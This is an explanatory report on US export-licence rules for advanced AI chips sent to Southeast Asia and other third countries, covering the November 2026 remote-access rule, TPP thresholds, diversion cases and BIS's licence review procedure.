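# US export licences for AI chips sent to Southeast Asia and other third countries: what they reveal about end use and what they demand of the licensing agency

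## How US export controls reach AI chips sold abroad

The United States controls foreign sales of advanced AI chips mainly through export licensing. A company that wants to send a controlled chip abroad, or to move one that is already abroad, may first need written permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes, administers and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS aimed the chip controls at China from the start. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to Chinese users. A licence requirement gives the government information about a sale and a chance to refuse it before the chips leave. It also delays shipments and takes staff time at BIS, which has lost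 about a fifth of its people since 2024.

### The parties to a sale

In late 2025 Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia's processors, shipped a GB300 NVL72 rack to a customer in Malaysia as a sample. The rack, which holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, later turned up in a data centre in Shanghai, although sending such chips there requires a US licence. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to the Malaysian buyer, which it has not named. The company told reporters on 30 November 2026 that it had obtained every export permit it needed and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations.

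The sale of an Nvidia AI chip abroad involves many companies. Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer (a foundry) in Taiwan makes it. A server maker such as Gigabyte, Dell or Supermicro builds it into a machine, which a distributor may buy and resell. On the buyer's side, US export rules distinguish between the purchaser, the intermediate consignee and the ultimate consignee. The intermediate consignee is typically an agent or forwarder who handles the goods on the way, and the ultimate consignee takes delivery. The end user is whoever puts the goods to use, which for most goods is the company that took delivery.

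The company that receives AI chips often isn't the one that uses them. In Johor, in southern Malaysia, the utility group YTL Power runs co-location data centres, which provide space, power, cooling and connectivity for other companies' machines. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In Bernama's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL denies that its data centres helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers and argues that the new US rule covers chip importers and sellers of computing services, not companies that only house the machines. If the newspaper's account is right, Alibaba used the chips without buying, receiving or housing them. A remote customer like this need not appear on any shipping document.

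The host government may not know who the buyers are either. In November 2026, Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation out of 117 approved projects, according to trade ministry figures cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Yet at the end of that month, the minister responsible, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, The Rakyat Post reported.

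### Why US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

The Gigabyte rack could have gone from a Taiwanese foundry to a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still covers it because of the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) sets out this rule as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. An older BIS text of the same section defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software.

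A foreign-made chip can meet the test in two ways. Its maker may have used listed US technology or software, such as American chip-design programs, to produce it. Or the chip may come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of listed US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine that is a direct product of that technology is enough. The leading foundries use many such machines. The chip must also be of a controlled kind, which for AI hardware means the control-list entries 3A090 (chips) and 4A090 (computers containing them) and a set of related entries whose numbers end in ".z".

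A geographical condition also applies, and BIS has widened it over time. It once covered only chips going to China or Macau. By 2024 it covered several groups of countries, plus Chinese-owned companies anywhere. It is now worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's reading of the new rule.

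The US also enforces these controls against foreign companies. In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping about $72 million of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. The goods were foreign-made, and BIS had jurisdiction only through the foreign direct product rule, according to the agency's announcement in *News and Updates*.

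Whether a chip that is "subject to the EAR" needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, end use and end user. The exporter has to check each of these, and many transactions turn out to need no licence.

### Licences, bans, exceptions and notifications

A licence is BIS's written permission for a specific export, reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or in-country transfer (a change of end user or end use within one foreign country). It often carries conditions. Unlike a ban, a licence requirement lets the exporter apply for permission, and the sale can go ahead if BIS agrees.

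An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy, the standard BIS announces for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, most applicants can expect to fail, and the licence requirement works much like a ban. When BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates in September 2025, it said the policy was generally a presumption of denial but that "exporters can always apply for a license". Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale. Under a presumption of approval, applying is closer to registering.

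Changing how licence applications are reviewed can matter more than changing which exports need a licence. Chips for China have needed a licence since 2022, yet between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports this figure from licensing data that a House committee released.

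Under a licence exception, an exporter checks that a sale meets published conditions and ships without applying for a licence. Some exceptions still require the exporter to notify BIS. In April 2024 BIS distinguished two exceptions for advanced chips on this basis. Exporters using Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) had to notify the agency, while those using Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) did not. A notification gives BIS some of the information in an application with much less work, but only for chips the exception covers. When BIS created NAC in 2023, it excluded the most powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres, which are the chips a cloud company in Johor would want.

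BIS can also approve named recipients in advance. In July 2026 it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers there without a licence. Other buyers in the country need a licence under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Destination, end user and end use

The simplest trigger for a licence is the chip's destination. Exports to a listed destination need a licence even if the buyer is reputable, unless an exclusion or exception applies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, sets this type of requirement for the five countries, with an exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent.

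An end-user trigger depends on who is involved, wherever they are. For AI chips, the important category is the restricted-country company, which has its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which includes China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that need a licence for most US-controlled goods. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the US had added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist.

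End use is harder to see from outside, because the same machine can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that before November 2026 the controls generally covered the delivery of chips to restricted-country companies, which could still lawfully rent capacity on chips that someone else owned in a third country. BIS now requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that chips will go into a data centre providing such companies with large amounts of computing power. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. Chips already installed in a data centre may also need a new authorisation, even long after delivery, if the operator starts renting them to different customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access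 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The Gigabyte rack shows how the triggers combine. When it left for Malaysia in late 2025, BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for chips sent there. The end-user control would have applied only if the unnamed buyer had a parent company based in a restricted country, and renting out the chips would not have required a licence. Sending the rack on to Shanghai did require one. American officials therefore had no application to review for the shipment to Malaysia, and whoever moved the rack to Shanghai had a strong incentive not to file one. Today the same delivery to Malaysia would need a licence before the rack left Taiwan, unless the buyer had a US headquarters or parent.

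### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes in the October 2023 rule from BIS (2023) define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Such an operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Manufacturers count it as two operations, hence the 2, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually just the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers multiplied.

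Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip, for example, performs 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. That is 1,125 MacTOPS, so the TPP is 2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000.

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable, since a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

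The October 2023 rule put a chip in the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP was at least 4,800. The B200's TPP is seven and a half times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Nvidia's older H200 has a TPP of 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters explainer. That is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold and almost ten times the 1,600 threshold. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as almost ten times over the limit, presumably referring to the lower threshold.

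BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. The November 2026 control on remote access applies above 12 million TPP, which 334 B200s would exceed.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They created the entries for advanced chips and the computers containing them, and required licences to export these to China. Reuters called this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to catch those chips and widened the controls in two ways. It extended the licence requirement to more of the countries that it lists for national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo reasons, including parts of the Middle East, but not to close partners. It also applied the requirement to companies from restricted countries wherever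 they operate, so that a Chinese firm could no longer avoid it by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most of the added countries, which suggests that it was more interested in monitoring the sales than in stopping them. The added countries did not include Malaysia, Singapore or the other three countries covered by the 2026 rule.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule to govern the spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced AI models. It included a "worldwide license requirement" for chips in class 3A090.a (BIS, 2025). On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended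 dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The formal repeal took another eighteen months, during which the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations but nobody enforced it. Reuters notes that data centres multiplied in places like Singapore, and that Chinese companies rented capacity in them to train and run AI models. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied, since some of them restated older BIS guidance. The confusion extended even to the control on Chinese companies' subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence wherever they were located, and that officials then disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap in the control.

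Policy towards China itself loosened during the same period. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, and with memory bandwidth below a set limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies but the B200 does not. Applicants must certify, among other things, that American customers will not face shortages, and must list the remote users in China and seven other places who would have access to the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. The change covered only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. An application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai could therefore get case-by-case review, while one for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still faced a presumption of denial.

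The November 2026 rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule added the five-country licence requirement and the control on remote access, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Following an executive order, it also refers to "super intelligence" (SI) chips where earlier rules said "AI". The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that within a week Nvidia had told Dell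 and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, and that cloud executives in the region complained that US officials had not explained how to apply for a licence.

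## Which shipments need a licence since November 2026

An exporter of advanced AI chips now has to check the destination country, the customers of the data centre that will run the chips, and the ownership of the buyer. Any one of these can make a licence necessary. For example, a sale to Germany may need one because the data centre has a Chinese customer.

### The destination

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use. So do chips that change hands within one of these countries, for instance when one Thai company sells a server to another. The October 2023 rule already covered more than forty destinations, including Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The November rule restored that list in place of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement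 and added the five countries to it.

The exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent applies only if the exporter reports to BIS every month. The reports cover the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In its summary of the rule, BIS says it chose all five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Trade patterns partly support this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. But high imports are weak evidence of smuggling, because data centres that rent capacity to Chinese tenants also import a lot of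 chips, and until November most companies thought such renting was legal. The import figures also do not explain why BIS chose Brazil.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system, and it may blacklist the companies involved.

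### The data centre's customers

The data-centre test, in a new § 744.24 of the EAR, applies everywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS allows no licence exceptions here. The limit applies to the computing power available to those companies, not the size of the shipment. One extra server can therefore need a licence if an operator's Chinese tenants are already over the limit, while an order for 10,000 chips may pass this test if the tenants use only a hundred chips in total.

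BIS did not translate the limit into hardware, so National Law Review did the division:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

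Press reports usually put the limit at about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Four racks of the kind Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia exceed that limit.

This is a small cluster by AI companies' standards. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a rough model to estimate that the rented clusters Chinese firms could use to train leading models are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, about 1,600 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. However, that allowance counted chips shipped, while the new limit counts capacity that restricted-country companies can use.

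BIS adds up the access that restricted-country companies have across "linked data centers", so an operator gains nothing by splitting capacity between them. Data centers count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

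According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts access by a customer from outside the restricted countries if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company or supplies models to one. For example, a Singapore start-up that trains a model on 1,000 H100s for a client in Shenzhen would put the data centre it rents from over the limit.

To show that it lacks "knowledge", an exporter must obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS added this requirement so that companies could not escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before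 shipping. A data centre that promises its customers confidentiality may therefore find that no exporter will sell to it without a licence. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations.

BIS exempts computing power that restricted-country companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media feeds do. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can do both jobs. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites used by Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepted a declaration that all the capacity this company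 rents serves video recommendations, a large part of the rented computing power would be exempt. The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption could open a very large loophole.

### After delivery, and during the transition

If an operator takes on new customers and its installed chips therefore fall under the data-centre test, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips then needs the licence, even a company that had no part in importing them. Exporters who ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

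BIS set two deadlines for business already under way. Shipments en route on 19 November can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Operators that miss this deadline "face future export restrictions".

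The 90-day provision is the vaguest part of the rule. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, though it probably means more than 12 million TPP. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by carrying on as before.

### The buyer's headquarters

The older control on sales to restricted-country companies, in force since November 2023, applies to sales of any size. Selling even one server to a Beijing group's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur requires a licence, unless one of a few licence exceptions applies.

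In November 2026, BIS changed its interpretation of whom the control covers. The control applies to chips "for" a restricted-country company, and BIS now says this includes chips the company buys through someone else and chips in a data centre where it is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. A small data centre can therefore need a licence even if the company's access is below the 12 million TPP limit. If an operator has 400 B200s and rents 250 of them to a Chinese firm, the firm has access to only 9 million TPP, but BIS would treat the chips as "for" that firm because it uses 62.5% of the site's computing power.

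A separate part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer ways of showing this when the designer is in a country to which exports need a licence and BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to Financial Times reporting cited by ChinaTalk.

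### Three cases

Malaysia is on the list, but a US cloud company with a data centre in Johor falls within the exclusion because its headquarters are American, so its supplier can ship without a licence and report each month. It is less clear whether a Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve an American tenant also qualifies, since the law firms describe the exclusion as covering US "ultimate consignees or end users". The exclusion removes only the licence requirement based on destination. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre test has no exception for US operators, so the US company still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. In early November, Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, at data centres in Southeast Asia, after US officials raised concerns. Even if every chip had been an H100, that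 lease would have been about 130 times the limit.

A Singaporean operator with a Chinese tenant is worse placed because it needs a licence for every new chip it brings into Singapore or Johor, however small the tenant. For chips it already has, the need for a licence depends on how much computing power the tenant rents. If the operator runs 2,000 B200s and the tenant rents 300, the tenant has access to 10.8 million TPP, or 15% of the site. Both figures are below the limits of 12 million TPP and 50%, so the operator doesn't need a licence. If the tenant rents another 100 chips, its access rises to 14.4 million TPP and the operator needs a licence, even though it has bought no new chips. If the operator expanded in Germany instead, the destination requirement would not apply, and only the tests on tenants and ownership would remain.

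The Thai operator with only local customers needs a licence for every import, even though it has no Chinese business. An American competitor nearby could rent 300 B200s to a Chinese company and still import more chips without a licence. BIS is worried that chips will disappear from these countries, and a licence requirement based on destination applies even if the operator lies about its customers. The Thai operator still has to share its customer checks with its supplier, because one of its local customers might be training models for a company in China.

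### Routes that stay open

Critics of the rule point out that Chinese companies can rent chips elsewhere, most obviously in the United States. The data-centre test applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that never left the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to correct this, but that may be harder than it sounds, because the existing control cannot apply without an export.

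The Chinese AI company Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A cluster that size is about 24 times the limit, so the data-centre test would apply in Frankfurt as in Johor. But chips for a European operator normally need no licence on grounds of destination, so the rule depends on honest customer checks. BIS receives no application unless somebody in the supply chain learns who the tenant is and reports it. The same is true of the Philippines, which is on neither the old list nor the new one.

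A Chinese firm could also stay within the limits of the data-centre test by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, provided it rents less than half of each site. This would be of some use for running finished models, but it would be a poor way to train a leading model, which takes thousands of chips working together.

These gaps matter less today than they may in a few years. ChinaTalk reports that three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that the research institute Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and that most of the rest is on the Indonesian island of Batam. Almost all of it is therefore in countries BIS has just added. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule legally covers nearly all the leading-edge capacity that Chinese companies visibly rent. Building replacements elsewhere would take time, though Chinese tenants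 could move faster if they found existing capacity in Europe or America.

### Between May 2025 and November 2026

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it became unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) explains why. The requirement for these subsidiaries was originally in a section of the EAR about end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for those chips, into another section, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could argue that the control on subsidiaries had lapsed too.

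BIS rejected that argument. It explained that the control on subsidiaries was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce covered only sales that did not involve restricted-country companies. A sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had therefore needed a licence throughout. On 17 June BIS added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to continue using chips they already had "until further notice".

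The record mostly supports BIS on this point. *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, law-firm advice on Mondaq from the time of the May 2025 announcement, listed the licence requirement for companies worldwide with a Chinese parent among the controls that BIS had not announced plans to change. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, though it is unclear whether they applied before the guidance. Still, exporters had evidently been unsure, and BIS waited a year to answer. It published the guidance on a Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) call a rare weekend release.

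In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use that the supplier should look into. It also warned that foreign companies training such models could end up on the Entity List. But a red flag is not a general licence requirement, and Chinese companies kept renting chips. In early 2026 the administration was considering a different replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, based on order size. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simplified process, while buyers of more than 200,000 would have had to invest in American data centres. The November rule has no such tiers.

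### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, so nothing is exported. BIS confirmed this position in 2014, and the cloud industry relied on it.

Congress then took up the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS had argued for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new powers from Congress. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

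BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". It already required a licence to send chips to a restricted-country company, and it now wants to stop that company from using the same chips over a network. The rule is also written to look like an ordinary export control, in that it generally applies to someone who ships or transfers a chip knowing it will go to a forbidden use. This argument seems fairly strong for new shipments, since goods do cross a border and the EAR has long restricted exports by end use.

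The argument is weaker for chips that arrived lawfully and have not moved since. BIS can cover these chips only by calling a change of customers a "transfer". The 90-day deadline goes further, because it also applies to operators whose customers have not changed. An operator in Johor that challenged the rule would probably start with the deadline.

BIS also states in the rule's preamble that the 2023 control always covered main remote users as well as buyers, and that anyone who broke the requirement should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. If BIS is right, some suppliers have been violating the EAR for three years through conduct they thought was legal. National Law Review treats the claim as sleight of hand, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre deals "contestable".

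BIS's reading has some support, because the 2023 control used "for", which is a broader word than "to". But BIS did not withdraw its 2009 opinion when it wrote that control. In 2025 it also described training models for Chinese companies as a red flag, although on its present reading much of that business already needed a licence. A supplier who asked a lawyer in 2024 whether a Malaysian data centre could rent most of its chips to Alibaba could reasonably have expected the answer to be yes.

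BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. By 5 December 2026 it had posted reporting instructions, which it warned might change, and answers to frequently asked questions. Its home page showed no amendment to the rule that day.

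## How a licence application is decided

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to send ten GB300 NVL72 racks to a cloud company in Johor that has no American parent. It now needs a licence, so it files an application in SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, describing the racks, the buyer and the planned use. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for filing. BIS then processes the application under *Part 750* of the EAR. The time limits in that part date from 1996, and the November rule did not change them.

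### From filing to referral

The legal time limit starts when BIS registers the application, which may be later than the filing date. If missing information prevents registration, BIS tries to contact the exporter and returns the application if it can't reach them. A registered application goes to a licensing officer, who for AI chips probably works in the AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division, whose director is the technical contact for BIS's November rule.

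BIS has nine days for the first stage. The officer confirms the classification of the racks, asks for missing documents, and returns the application if the sale needs no licence. The officer must also consider the end use, the reliability of every party to the sale, and any government intelligence on them. By the ninth day BIS should have approved the application, told the exporter it intends to refuse, or sent the file to other departments with its analysis and recommendation.

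Under Part 750, BIS must decide applications without referral as far as possible. But the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application unless they have told BIS they don't need to see that type. BIS controls advanced chips for reasons of "regional stability", one of the main concerns of both Defense and State. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation, though it also has semiconductor experts. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, all three departments have reviewed applications under the chip rules.

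In *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo Pacific*, testimony to Congress on behalf of BIS, Kendler (2024) named the offices that review licence applications for the other departments: the Defense Technology Security Administration, Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration, and State's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The departments can also consult specialist groups on missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. Part 750 lists no such group for AI chips.

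### The 90-day limit

BIS must resolve an application within 90 calendar days of registering it, or refer it to the President. Part 750 gives each stage its own limit, and together they use up exactly 90 days:

| Stage | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
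| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

If all the departments agree, BIS can decide soon after day 39, or earlier if they reply early. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress asked BIS to make its best efforts to decide within about 30 days, but this request is a "sense of Congress", which does not bind the agency.

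An exporter can wait much longer than 90 days without BIS breaking the limit, because several things stop the clock:

- **Questions to the exporter.** A reviewing department has ten days to point out missing information, and the time the exporter takes to supply it does not count. Nor do delays the exporter agrees to, for example while it answers BIS's questions or considers proposed conditions.
- **Pre-licence checks.** US officials may check that the buyer is real and reliable before BIS decides. The time does not count if officials request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and report their analysis within five days of finishing. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.
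- **Other governments.** BIS may refuse to approve a sale unless the destination's government gives assurances about the end use. The wait for those assurances does not count if the Commerce and State departments make their requests promptly. Time spent on consultations that an international agreement requires does not count either.

The clock also restarts if BIS returns an application and the exporter files it again. Section 750.4 does not automatically grant a licence when BIS misses the limit. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

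A pending application will not satisfy the 17 February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese tenants, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). An operator could count on an answer in time only if BIS registered its application on the day the rule took effect and nothing paused the review period. For an application registered on 5 December, BIS has until 5 March to decide. BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applied promptly and is still waiting in February.

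### When the departments disagree

A department that wants BIS to refuse a licence must explain why within 30 days and cite the legal basis. If it does not reply in time, it is treated under Part 750 as having no objection, so Defense cannot block the ten racks by delaying its reply.

If Defense objects because it suspects that the Johor company has a Chinese tenant, while State and BIS want to approve, the application goes to the Operating Committee. The exporter may present information in person at an open session. The committee's chair considers the departments' recommendations but can decide without a majority. If Defense still objects, it has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the appeal in writing.

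The Advisory Committee decides by majority vote, so the other departments can overrule Commerce there. Only the head of a department can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and then to the President. Few cabinet secretaries are likely to spend time on a shipment of ten racks, though they might well appeal a decision about a cluster of 100,000 chips. This gives the Operating Committee's chair a lot of power over ordinary shipments.

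The schedule depends on these committees meeting. Warren asked in her letter whether BIS was still convening them regularly, and whether Under Secretary Kessler was reviewing applications himself.

### Approval, return or denial

Even without special conditions, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application and its supporting letters. The exporter must tell the buyer and the end users what the licence allows and which conditions apply to them. If the exporter lied or concealed an important fact, the licence is void from the date of issue. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice.

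Some changes to a licensed export need no new licence or notice to BIS. The buyer may change its address within the same country, and the exporter can usually switch to a different forwarder in that country. An officer who wants the racks to stay in a particular building in Johor should make that a condition of the licence.

BIS returns an application "without action" when it has registered the application but cannot correct a serious defect in it. A return is not a refusal, and the exporter can fix the problem and file again, which starts a new 90-day period.

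Before denying an application, BIS sends the exporter a letter saying it intends to do so. The letter must give the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, the reasons. It must also describe any changes that would make BIS reconsider, which for the racks might mean a smaller order or a ban on certain tenants. The exporter has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the exporter otherwise by the 45th day, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal.

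### What the review policies ask of the officer

The table shows the main review policies for advanced chips since November, based on summaries by A&O Shearman and National Law Review.

| Policy | Main uses | What the officer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | Countries on the older list that are not under an arms embargo; the United Arab Emirates | Whether there is a good enough reason to refuse |
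| Case-by-case review | The five new countries; data centres above 12 million TPP; some less powerful chips for China | Whether the sale is acceptable, with no default answer |
| Presumption of denial | Other sales to China, Macau and embargoed countries, or to companies based there | Whether the applicant has produced enough evidence to overcome the presumption |

One result is that a local buyer in Laos, which borders China, starts from a presumption of approval, while one in Singapore does not.

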